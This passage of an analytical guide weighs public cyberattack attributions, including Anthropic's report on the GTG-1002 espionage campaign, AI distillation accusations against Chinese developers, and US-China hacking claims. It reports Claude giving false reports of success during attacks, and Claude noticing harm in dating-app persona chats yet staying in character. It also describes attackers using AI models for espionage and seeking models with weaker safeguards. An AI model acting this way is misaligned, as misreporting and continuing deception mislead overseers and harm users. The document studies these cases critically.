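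The Stack cited a concrete earlier case of overclaiming. In 2024 Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, wrote that the company's Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan showed that the flaw and the repair both seemed to be hallucinated, and Clinton backed down. Together with the thousandfold error in the announcement, this is a reason to discount Anthropic's more impressive claims about what its models can do. It is less relevant to whether the attack took place. A company writing pure advertising would probably have left out the invented passwords, and would not have told Congress that attackers used its product for up to two weeks before it noticed.

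### Did anyone else confirm it?

American politicians soon repeated the accusation, but their source was Anthropic. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cited the November report for the link to China in its letter inviting the company to testify. Senators Hassan and Ernst relied on the same report in a letter to the National Cyber Director. They attributed the Chinese link to Anthropic in their opening sentence, but then described the operation as established fact.

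At the hearing on 17 December, Representative Seth Magaziner dropped the attribution's remaining qualifications, saying that the Chinese government had "just launched the first-ever AI-powered cyber attack against our country" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He and another member used the case to criticize a decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Nobody asked Graham to defend the attribution. When a member asked what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA could see of such incidents, Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics. His written statement gave more of Anthropic's reasoning, but the hearing produced no sign that a government agency had independently reached the same conclusion.

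The other witnesses could not confirm it either. Michael Coates, a security investor, cited Anthropic's report. Royal Hansen of Google referred to "the attack described by Anthropic". Google has its own threat intelligence group, and in his written testimony Hansen described AI-enabled malware that the group had found, but not this campaign.

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques that many defenders use. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes GTG-1002 as a "likely China nexus espionage actor", which is weaker than anything Anthropic had written in 2025. The entry does not appear to be independent confirmation, because its reference list, which the security firm Glexia reproduces in *C0062*, contains only two sources on the campaign, Anthropic's report and Anthropic's announcement. Glexia advises readers to treat the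 entry as information about behaviour and "not an attribution claim".

Some specialists accepted the account. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, called the campaign "something that actually happened", but his article is about the hearing and presents no separate evidence. Lee also referred to about 30 "US targets", and Coates likewise placed the targets "across the United States". Anthropic had called them global, and Graham's testimony mentions "foreign governments and global companies". Other retellings contained different errors. CyberScoop wrote that the hackers had used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations", when Anthropic had claimed only a handful of breaches. Heise reported that the attack was ultimately prevented, leaving out those breaches, and changed "high confidence" to "highly likely".

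China responded on 14 November 2025, the day after the announcement. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript of that day's press conference, spokesperson Lin Jian said he was "not familiar with the specifics", called such accusations groundless and rejected "smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". He was right that Anthropic had published no evidence for the Chinese link by then. He did not dispute any detail or offer another explanation.

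No government, victim or security firm seems to have published independent confirmation or a refutation of the campaign since the report. If Anthropic did share its indicators as widely as it says, several organisations could have published either. Their silence is hard to interpret, because sharing agreements often forbid publication and companies rarely disclose thefts voluntarily.

### A verdict on each claim

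The attack very likely happened. Anthropic says it reported the campaign to authorities, partners and victims, any of whom could have exposed a fabrication, and it published details that embarrassed the company. The figure of about 30 targets is credible because an AI company can see target lists in its records. The claim of "a handful" of break-ins is plausible but less certain, because Claude's output often included false reports of success.

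AI probably did most of the hands-on work. The 80 to 90% figure is best read as a rough estimate, by the company that sells the model, of AI's share of the steps in the attacks, excluding the framework that made them possible. Anthropic has not published enough to show how much more the attackers achieved with AI than they would have with ordinary automation.

Readers can judge little about the people behind the attack, because Anthropic has named no individual and has not publicly matched GTG-1002 to any group that other researchers track. The shared framework and hidden network do make it reasonable to believe that the accounts belonged to one organised group.

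The published reasons make it more likely than not that the operators worked from China. They give weaker support to the claim that the Chinese government sponsored them. Anthropic may have excellent evidence of sponsorship, and its investigators saw far more than they described, but outsiders have no basis for sharing their high confidence. That could change quickly if Anthropic described the infrastructure overlap, or if a second firm used its own data to match the same servers to a known group. Until then, it is accurate to say that Anthropic attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but the public evidence is not enough to state as fact that China did it.

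## Step four: asking what the accuser stands to gain

When an accuser publishes as little as Anthropic did about GTG-1002, readers tend to judge its motives instead. An accuser's interests affect which attacks become public, when, and in what words, but knowing them helps much less in deciding whether a particular accusation is true.

### Why governments accuse

In *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (2021), Egloff and Max Smeets offer a framework for governments deciding whether to go public. Egloff and Smeets list six goals that a public accusation might serve:

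| Goal | How an accusation could help |
|---|---|
| Setting norms | Marks certain behaviour as unacceptable |
| Coercion | Shames or punishes attackers so that they stop or hold back |
| Disruption | Makes attackers replace exposed tools and look for the leak |
| Defence | Prompts possible victims to protect themselves |
| Building a coalition | Shows that several governments see the same threat |
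| Reputation | Shows the public, and whoever sets the budget, that an agency is good at its job |

Coercion gets the most attention from scholars, but most of them doubt that it works against hackers. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University study of nine hacking groups that were publicly exposed. It found that the disclosures had "unequivocally failed" to deter similar attacks, but the groups did pause their operations, so exposure at least disrupted them.

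A government may name a state to help defenders, even when the culprit's identity hardly matters. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), explained in 2020 why the agency had publicly said that Russian military intelligence was using a particular software flaw. Network administrators lack the time and money to fix every flaw, she said, but they move quickly when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using one.

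Reputation matters because outsiders can't observe how good an agency is at attribution. A famous case can help an agency defend its budget or keep a rival out of its area of responsibility.

The form of an accusation often hints at its goal. Technical indicators and advice on repairs suggest defence or disruption, while many co-signing governments suggest coalition-building. Most accusations serve several goals at once.

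### Why governments often keep quiet

Egloff and Smeets group the considerations for and against going public under four headings. The first is intelligence: how sure the government is, what sources it would lose, and whether someone else is about to publish anyway. The second is the severity of the attack. Most states spy, so espionage is awkward to condemn, and some attackers enjoy the attention. If Britain blamed the Islamic State group for briefly taking a government website offline, the accusation might only make the group look more dangerous than it is.

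The third heading is the geopolitical situation. Allies hack each other regularly, usually to spy, and a government has more to lose by accusing one. The fourth is what the government can do after the accusation, such as imposing sanctions or rallying allies. An accusation can also encourage others to copy the accused. Some observers think Iran expanded its influence operations partly because it saw how much attention Russia's had received.

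A Dutch case shows how these considerations combine. On 13 April 2018, Dutch counterintelligence caught four GRU officers in a car parked near the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The car held equipment for breaking into the organisation's network. The organisation's scientists were then testing samples from Salisbury, England, where someone had poisoned the former Russian officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter.

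The Dutch government said nothing in public for almost six months. It used the time to seek diplomatic support alongside Britain and the United States, then announced the case on 4 October. American prosecutors charged seven Russian officers the same day, and within a day seventeen other states and two international organisations had given their support.

The timing was political, but the evidence was excellent. Dutch officials showed copies of the men's passports, photographs of the equipment and a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport. They could release this evidence because arresting people in a car park reveals few secret sources. Dismissing the accusation because it was stage-managed would have been a mistake, since the GRU was responsible.

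Egloff and Smeets assume that governments don't knowingly accuse the wrong party. Their framework therefore helps explain why a government publishes an accusation it believes, but it can't help a reader catch a government that is lying.

### What AI companies gain and risk

Egloff and Smeets leave companies out because companies' considerations are likely to differ from those of states. An AI company has no foreign policy to advance, but a report on misuse can affect its standing with customers, competitors, regulators and investors.

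One benefit is a reputation for safety. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) covered a finding very favorable to OpenAI, that ChatGPT had refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Reports of misuse also make a model look powerful, since spies and rival companies presumably choose models that work.

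Reports can also support a company's policy goals. Anthropic favours limits on selling advanced chips to China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of covertly training their models on Claude's outputs, and argued that such copying needs advanced chips and therefore reinforces "the rationale for export controls".

Investors are another audience, and Anthropic was preparing its share listing when it published its September 2026 report. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) pointed out that the report also came two days after one of the company's researchers, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The report covers eight months of investigations and seven kinds of misuse. Anthropic can't have put that together in two days, so at most the resignation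 might have affected the day of release.

Publishing a report can also embarrass the accuser. In the same report, Anthropic described a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users. The studio had told the users that everyone on the apps was human. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character anyway, including when users disclosed serious illness. A report like this gives customers reason to ask why the safeguards failed, and reminds them that the company can examine their conversations.

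These pressures encourage a company to portray the attackers as formidable and itself as vigilant. So its claims about how skilled the attackers were, and how quickly it stopped them, need better evidence than its other claims.

### Why victims want or fear a state label

A company that has lost its customers' data may want to blame a foreign government, because nobody expects an ordinary business to keep out a spy agency. Mike Egan, a lawyer who advises hacked companies, said on a panel at the RSAC security conference that some clients think this way (Channel Dive, 2026). He called this a misconception, because customers who hear that North Korea has their data start to wonder how it will be used, and the story stays in the news longer.

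Insurance gives victims a stronger reason to avoid blaming a state. Many businesses are insured against cyberattacks, and blaming a foreign government can trigger an exclusion for acts of war. Egan said he was examining several clients' incidents with that in mind. A victim that expects to lose its payout will be reluctant to name a state, whatever its investigators have found, while its insurer would gain if a state were blamed.

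For companies listed on a stock exchange, an announcement about an attack is a regulated statement, and they may have to correct it publicly if they change their minds. Brett Callow, a consultant on the same panel, warned that the accused may also retaliate.

A victim that names a state could lose an insurance payout, so silence about the culprit is weak evidence that no state was involved. Naming a state despite that risk is a costly signal, which a victim probably wouldn't send unless it believed the accusation. But outsiders rarely know the terms of the policy.

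### Which attacks go unreported

The best-documented effect of accusers' interests is on which cases they choose to report. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021) collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018 to see how often security firms covered attacks on civil society, meaning activists, journalists and non-profit groups. Security firms had written 629 of the reports and independent research centres the other 71.

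The study found that 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) mentioned such attacks, and only 22 made them the main subject. Just eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although the independent group Citizen Lab had found spyware infrastructure in 51 countries by 2018.

Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to business incentives. Public reports are mainly marketing for paid intelligence and protection, so firms prefer to report on new techniques, famous attackers and victims who resemble rich customers. Firms have less reason to cover attacks on activists, who seldom have much money and can often be fooled by simple tricks.

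Hackers' lack of interest in activists doesn't explain the gap. The firms published 57 reports on APT28, the GRU group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard, but only 15 mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. Yet in one APT28 phishing campaign, the security firm SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets belonged to civil society, second only to the military at 41%.

Commercial reports also concentrated on a few states. When they blamed a state for attacking civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres blamed those three countries for six campaigns and blamed other governments, including Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia, for eleven.

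These numbers are small, and the independent centres also choose their cases. Ronald Deibert, who co-wrote the study, directs Citizen Lab, which has its own interest in showing that commercial firms neglect its field. But the study makes a modest claim and doesn't accuse the firms of inventing attacks or blaming the wrong states. All 35 accusations could be correct, and a reader who counted them would still get a distorted idea of who attacks activists.

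Western firms' reports on Western hackers have also declined notably in number and depth, according to *The rise of responsible behavior* (Yoffe, Matania and Sommer, 2025), which examined reports from 2010 to 2022. It describes an early "Age of Innocence", when firms published mainly for business reasons, and a later period when geopolitical considerations increasingly influenced whether they published. Some of the decline may also be because Western agencies have become better at hiding.

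AI companies may have somewhat different blind spots from security firms. They watch their own users, so they can notice an attack on an activist who isn't a paying customer. Anthropic's September 2026 report includes surveillance systems for tracking dissidents, and the nine influence operations it describes came from places including Turkey, the Persian Gulf, South Asia and Europe, as well as Russia and Iran. But Anthropic chose cases that were notable and novel, and security firms choose theirs in much the same way.

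### The distillation accusations

During 2026, the US government took up accusations about distillation first made by AI companies. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is a normal technique that AI companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about developers who covertly distill a competitor's models.

The companies made the first accusations. According to the website Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee on China in February that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers. On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

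Congress and the White House followed. On 22 April a House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory naming six companies. Anthropic published its second account two days later.

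| Company | Anthropic, February | Agencies, 8 September | Anthropic, 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Named | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Named | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named | Resold access through a shell company |
| Alibaba | Not named | Named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
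| StepFun | Not named | Named | Not named |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | Not named | Not named | Bought transcripts from resellers |

#### Did the copying happen?

Anthropic said in support of its February accusation that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts, and that it had traced some of the accounts to specific researchers at the company. It also said that details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't examine any of these records, so the claim is at grade two on the scale from step two. But the reasoning is specific, and OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek, so the covert copying very probably happened.

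The agencies' advisory is less careful than its long lists of model names suggest. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. By the agencies' own account, R1 came out in early 2025, before either model was released. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions of V3, but then the agencies' dates are wrong. The agencies also listed GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot copied, though OpenAI lets anyone download it for free.

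The agencies and Anthropic also don't quite agree. The agencies said Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top generally available model. Anthropic wrote that only one distillation case had involved a model of that class or above. The only company it described as trying to copy Fable was Zhipu, which gave up. Moonshot could have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller, but neither the agencies nor Anthropic said it did. Mistakes and mismatches like these cast little doubt on the copying itself, but they are a good reason not to quote the advisory's details as settled.

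#### Does copying explain China's progress?

Anthropic also wrote in February that these companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The agencies went further and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, citing its scale and sophistication.

The scale of the copying doesn't show how much it mattered. To judge that, one would have to know what else went into the models and how good they would have been without it. Anthropic's February figures for DeepSeek come to less than 1% of the exchanges it counted for the three companies, although DeepSeek may have taken more from other providers. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can help a great deal with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but that shows only what is possible.

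This is also the claim that the accusers most want people to believe. The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data from distillation. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) noted that the $5.6 million figure had made DeepSeek a global story. Export controls look futile if Chinese developers can match American models cheaply and on their own, but more worthwhile if those developers depend on copying.

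#### What the timing shows

Kratsios's memo came three weeks before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping planned for 14 May, according to The Next Web. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Trump was expected to seek economic concessions in Beijing. AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) noted that the September advisory also preceded talks between the two leaders planned for that month. On the day the advisory appeared, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told an audience in Dallas that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

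Governments have timed accusations this way before. Egloff and Smeets describe how the United States unsealed its 2014 indictment of Chinese army officers during preparations for a presidential summit, which pushed cybersecurity up the agenda. Something similar may have happened twice in 2026. But the April memo also came a day after the House committee's vote. That year had two leaders' meetings, a bill and a continuing dispute over chips, so almost any date would have been close to a relevant event.

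Even if officials chose both dates for leverage, that would explain only when they published. It wouldn't discredit the evidence, some of which was older. Anthropic had accused three of the six companies in February, almost three months before the first planned summit.

#### Covert copying is not an attack by a state

The accusation against the Chinese government is much narrower than the one against the companies. The agencies wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not allege that the government supported or ordered it. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to particular companies "with high confidence" and did not claim that the state had ordered them.

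The conduct also differs from the espionage in earlier sections. The agencies accused the companies of breaking American providers' terms of use and evading limits on where customers may be located. Anthropic added that the proxy services selling access use false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen keys. Those acts may well be crimes, but they don't make distillation an operation by Chinese intelligence.

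US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of covertly copying American models and think the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing calls the accusations unfounded. News coverage blurred the difference between the companies and the government. The Axios headline said the United States was accusing "China". CyberScoop reported that the agencies considered distillation a critical part of "China's AI industrial policy", but the passage it quoted was about the companies' own development strategy.

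### "They benefit, so it is false"

Anthropic wants export controls, and its distillation reports help the case for them. Some readers will conclude that the reports are false, or at least can be ignored.

Rejecting accusations because the accuser benefits would mean rejecting almost all of them, since people seldom accuse a foreign state in public unless they hope to achieve something. That would include the Dutch case, despite evidence such as the taxi receipt. Interested parties are also often the only ones with evidence. If Alibaba did run thousands of fake accounts on Claude, Anthropic benefits from exposing it but is also best placed to know.

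The opposite mistake is to ignore motives altogether. In 2014 the security firm Norse got a lot of publicity by insisting that North Korea had not hacked Sony, but later evidence strongly suggested that it had.

A more useful test is whether the accuser would have said the same thing if it were false, which depends on what it would gain and how easily it could get away with it. Suppose Anthropic had invented the accounts it attributed to Alibaba. Alibaba is a large company with shares traded in New York, and it could sue or publish a rebuttal. Other AI providers and the proxy services might hold records that contradict the story, and Anthropic's employees would know it was false. The risk would be considerable, especially just before a share sale. Exaggerating how much Claude contributed to Chinese models would be far safer, because nobody outside the Chinese companies can measure it.

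The weight given to an accuser's motive should vary from claim to claim, even within the same document. It should count most when a claim is vague, hard to check and close to what the accuser wants, as with the claim about the "critical core" of Chinese AI development.

Motives can also mislead honest people. Investigators who expect to find a Chinese laboratory behind a group of fake accounts may stop looking once they have found one. Asking what other explanations the accuser tested might reveal this kind of error, but asking whether the accuser is lying won't.

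### Statements against interest

People are generally more believable when they say something that hurts them. To apply this test, a reader has to work out whether the statement really does hurt the speaker, which can be tricky, as a report by OpenAI shows.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Iranian operators made up names for seven fake Western journalists and got nearly 100 articles published under those names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also used ChatGPT to write many social media comments, which appeared to draw little attention.

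OpenAI's finding that the Iranian comments had little effect is only partly a statement against interest. A team that investigates propaganda looks more important if the propaganda works, but OpenAI also sells the tool that wrote the comments, and the finding reassures regulators and customers. The company has reported similar results for years. When it published its first report on influence operations in May 2024, The Decoder noted that none had risen above the second category on a six-level scale of impact. The finding about the Iranian comments is believable mostly because outsiders can look up how many people replied to a post.

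The Russian half of the report is less reassuring. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, whose employees in Latin America apparently did not know who they were working for. OpenAI put this campaign in the fifth category, higher than any it had disrupted before, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

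This admission is less embarrassing than it sounds, because OpenAI also said that in most cases it had not seen the operators use its models to create the campaign's content. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. The high rating therefore makes the discovery more impressive without making ChatGPT responsible for the campaign's success.

The operators who wrote those internal reports are also an interested party. Huo (2026) explains in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russians used the chatbot to update their bosses, and people who report to a boss have reason to exaggerate. Their boast that news outlets had picked up their false stories is weak evidence until someone finds the coverage. Officials publicly denied some of the stories, which is much better evidence that those stories spread, because anyone can check the denials.

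Anthropic made a clearer admission in its September report. It wrote that Zhipu's employees, after failing to copy Fable's hacking abilities, switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model because they thought the safeguards on both were weaker. This account benefits Anthropic by praising Fable and criticising a competitor, but it also discloses that one of Anthropic's own products was an easier target. The dating-app case is more damaging, because Anthropic gained little by revealing that Claude had noticed the harm and carried on.

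Admissions like these make the admitted facts more credible and are some evidence that the company is candid in general. They give much less support to unrelated claims in the same report. A company could admit to a weak safeguard and still overstate its case against a foreign government, and it might even admit small faults to gain readers' trust on larger matters.

Governments can also make statements that hurt their own interests, but outsiders may not know what those interests are. If the White House was hoping for a friendly meeting with Xi in September 2026, publishing the advisory beforehand put that at risk, which suggests that officials believed what they wrote. If it wanted a bargaining chip, it risked little by publishing, and the advisory's timing is no reason to believe the agencies more.

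## Step five: weighing denials and counter-accusations

The accused government has interests too, and it nearly always denies the accusation. In *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a study by American and Chinese scholars, Scott Collard observes that states are quick to deny responsibility because cyber operations are secret.

A denial should barely change anyone's mind, because innocent states deny accusations about as often as guilty ones do. Suppose, using invented figures, that guilty governments issue a denial 97 times in 100 and wrongly accused ones 99 times. A denial is then 0.98 times as likely from a guilty government as from an innocent one, a likelihood ratio close to one. Any realistic figures would give a similar result.

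A reply is worth more if a guilty government would have found it hard to give. One example is a rebuttal showing that a specific, checkable claim in the accusation is false. Beijing had an opportunity to do this in September 2026, because the American advisory on distillation gave impossible dates for some of DeepSeek's copying.

The accused can also offer another account of what happened. Saying that someone else did it is much easier than producing rental records that show who paid for the attackers' server. Cooperating with an inquiry, for instance by handing over logs or letting investigators question employees, can make a denial more credible because a guilty government would risk exposure. But a guilty government could still stage the inquiry or blame a freelancer for an officer's work, so outsiders have to check this kind of reply too.

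Innocent governments often offer none of these, so a bare denial is not a sign of guilt. Opening a military network to foreign investigators would expose unrelated secrets, and a ministry may not know what all its contractors are doing. Fan Yang, a legal scholar at Xiamen University who also contributed to the study, notes that international law generally puts the burden of proof on the state making the claim, and he opposes proposals to shift it to the accused in cyber cases.

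A public accusation may also make the accused state less likely to give a useful answer. Yang wants accusers to consult the accused confidentially first, within a time limit, as members of the World Trade Organization do in trade disputes. Collard's model is a 1972 agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union used attachés and yearly meetings to deal with dangerous encounters between their ships. When a complaint is private, a government can discipline a reckless unit without admitting anything publicly. But outside observers would see even less of the evidence.

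### The exchange of August 2026

The US seizure of domains used by the Chinese hacking group QTFY led to a typical exchange. The most detailed American account is *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory that the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF) published on 26 August, the day the Justice Department announced the seizures.

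The agencies identified QTFY's employer as Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, a company founded in 2018. They published a 23-entry timeline, which includes the theft of data from more than 300 organisations in May 2024, and listed file fingerprints and hundreds of internet addresses and domains. One domain contains the name "xinjiuwei", which gives outsiders a lead, although anyone could have registered it. On the scale from step two, the technical evidence is at least grade three. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a researcher at Black Lotus Labs, part of the internet company Lumen, had been tracking the activity for more than 18 months, so the government was not the only observer.

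The evidence for the state link is weaker, so this part of the accusation is grade two. The agencies wrote that Xinjiuwei does business with two units of the Ministry of State Security and that QTFY's members include former soldiers. But the details they gave about those units concern other companies, such as the contractor i-Soon, which had two contracts with one of the units in 2019. The agencies also inferred from browser traces that Chinese government personnel had used QTRouter, the group's tool for hiding where attacks come from, but did not explain there how the traces distinguish officials from contractors.

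The FBI also said that QTFY had customers outside the Chinese government, as Greig reported, so some of the listed attacks may have been for those customers. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Justice Department said there was "probable cause" to believe its claims about how the domains were used. Probable cause requires reasonable grounds, a much lower standard than the proof needed for a conviction.

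The agencies wrote only one sentence about AI, saying that QTFY had been "heavily researching and integrating AI into their processes" for two years. The claim is grade one because the agencies gave no model, task or example, and anyone who called QTFY's campaign AI-enabled would be relying on that sentence alone.

The next day, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong" (Feng 2026, *China rejects US cyber smear*). Lin's objection is wrong about the technical evidence but has some merit regarding the claimed link to the Chinese state. In the remarks Feng quotes, Lin did not dispute any particular server, date or company.

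He could have pointed out mistakes. The agencies gave one server's address in two forms, listed at least four addresses as last seen before they were first seen, and gave three organisations the same Chinese name. These look like clerical errors, and correcting them would not clear anyone. Evidence about Xinjiuwei's actual customers would have been a much better answer.

Lin also made a counter-accusation, repeating the Ministry of State Security's October 2025 claim that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had attacked China's National Time Service Center. He said Washington had never responded. In fact, an NSA official had told The Record that the agency "does not confirm nor deny" such allegations (*China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center*). If the NSA gives that answer whether or not an allegation is true, the answer is as uninformative as China's denials.

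Both accusations could be true, and even if the NSA broke into the time centre, that doesn't show who ran QTFY's platforms. The counter-accusation bears more on whether the United States can credibly call such behaviour unacceptable. American officials have sometimes conceded this. After hackers stole US government personnel records in 2015, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. He added that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese" and that his own side would not have hesitated to do the same.

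### Checking China's accusation in the same way

The Chinese accusation deserves the same checks as the American one. China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, published a technical report. The state-run news site Huanqiu carried it in full under a headline beginning "Ironclad proof" (*铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布*).

CNCERT wrote that the attackers began spying on the phones of more than ten staff members in March 2022. That September they took login details from a network administrator's phone and used them to control an office computer. Between April and August 2023 they logged in to that computer more than 80 times through an anonymising network. They then installed increasingly advanced spying tools, and in 2024 they stole data from a server that controlled internet access.

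CNCERT published the addresses of some of the servers that controlled the tools, so the evidence for a break-in is grade three. Its case against the NSA depends mainly on three similarities:

- The main data-stealing tool closely resembled DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform, in its design and code.
- Another tool started itself by changing the same part of the Windows registry as tools from the Equation Group, hackers whom researchers associate with the NSA.
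- The tools encrypted their traffic in several layers, which CNCERT considers an upgrade of the method in an older NSA tool.

The resemblance to DanderSpritz is the best of these clues, but hackers calling themselves the Shadow Brokers put DanderSpritz online in 2017, so others could have copied it. CNCERT says the modules it found had new functions and were compiled between 2016 and 2018. The case against the NSA would be much stronger if independent researchers could show that the modules were built from the original source code. The compilation dates alone don't show this, because they are easy to forge. The registry trick is weak evidence because many hackers use it, and any careful spy might encrypt traffic in layers.

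CNCERT also noted that some of the logins took place in the early morning hours in Beijing. That is afternoon in Washington, but also in much of South America, and an intruder anywhere might wait until the office was empty.

The NSA is a reasonable suspect. The Record describes the centre as providing time services for national security applications and compares it to the US Naval Observatory, so an American spy agency would have good reason to be interested in it. Other countries' agencies might too. The claim that the NSA was responsible is grade two for anyone who can't examine the malware.

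The ministry also accused the NSA of preparing to "disable and sabotage" the centre's timing system. CNCERT says the attackers intended to attack this system, but it describes only spying and theft, and in its account the attackers got no further than the access server and a firewall. An intruder could later use the same access for sabotage, but the published account contains much better evidence of espionage than of sabotage.

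News coverage also made the toolkit sound larger than it was. Fortune (2025) relayed the ministry's claim of 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons". In the body of its report, CNCERT reaches 42 by counting tools, modules and malicious files together, and it groups the main tools into three families. The report's dates are also inconsistent, since it places the final stage in May and June 2024 but describes a theft on 13 July.

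The Record found that neither China's allies nor private security firms had supported China's accusation. This is weaker evidence against the accusation than it may seem, because Western firms rarely expose Western operations. China and the United States each gave good evidence of hacking but much less evidence of which government was responsible. A reader who accepts the American claim of state involvement on this basis but dismisses the Chinese one needs some other reason for treating them differently.

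### China's claim that the United States used AI

China had already accused the United States of an AI-assisted attack in April 2025. Police in Harbin said three NSA employees had attacked the Asian Winter Games, which the city hosted that February. They offered a reward for information about the three, according to *China accuses US of cyberattack during Asian Winter Games* (Ali, 2025). Global Times (2025) reported that investigators had traced internet addresses, identified the NSA's hacking unit, and also accused the University of California and Virginia Tech of taking part.

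Reports differ in how strongly they state the claim about AI. China Daily called the attacks "most likely assisted by artificial intelligence" and reported that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, saw "strong indications" of AI. DefenseMirror's *Chinese Police Accuses 3 U.S. NSA Operatives of Cyber Attacks* quotes him as saying there was "clear evidence" of AI "throughout the operation". Translation may explain some of the difference. Zhou also said that AI had written some of the code in real time and that the tools could find weaknesses and launch attacks by themselves.

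As reported, these conclusions come without the traces that led to them, so the AI claim is grade one. Investigators working for a victim can see code arriving and changing quickly, but they can't see the prompts that produced it. Ordinary automated tools can also change code quickly. To test Zhou's claim, outsiders would need the code and the reasons for ruling out ordinary automation. If he could identify the model, the provider could also search its records.

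The Record noted that China usually releases no technical details with its hacking accusations, which raises suspicions about them. The Harbin accusation is more specific because it names three people, but the names help outsiders only if outsiders can see what connects those people to the attacks. China's virus response centre counted more than 270,000 attacks from abroad on the games' systems, so many that most were probably automated probes.

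Zhou's company took part in the investigation, so his support is not independent. It also sells security products and told Feng that it now uses AI to detect attacks, so it benefits if customers fear AI-powered hackers. Anthropic has a similar interest, but it could see its users' prompts.

Anthropic called the GTG-1002 operation the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Zhou had described AI launching attacks autonomously seven months earlier. The claims are not identical, and Anthropic published far more detail, but whether GTG-1002 was the first reported case depends partly on whose reports one counts.

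China's security minister, Chen Yixin, was more careful in September 2026. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reported that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking capabilities. Chen wrote that "some countries and organizations" could now find flaws quickly and complete complex attacks automatically, but he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. He was warning about what the models can do, and reporting that as an accusation would repeat the mistake of treating Leon Panetta's 2012 speech as blaming Iran for Shamoon.

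Chen did not discuss China's own use of AI for hacking. His article appeared days after Anthropic described Chinese-speaking hackers using Claude, but it answered none of Anthropic's claims.

### Must an accuser show its evidence?

Lin's complaint that the QTFY statement "lacks evidence" reflects a longstanding dispute. China and Russia have held since 2015 that states must substantiate their accusations. The United States and Britain say international law doesn't require states to disclose evidence. Step six discusses the United Nations text on this point.

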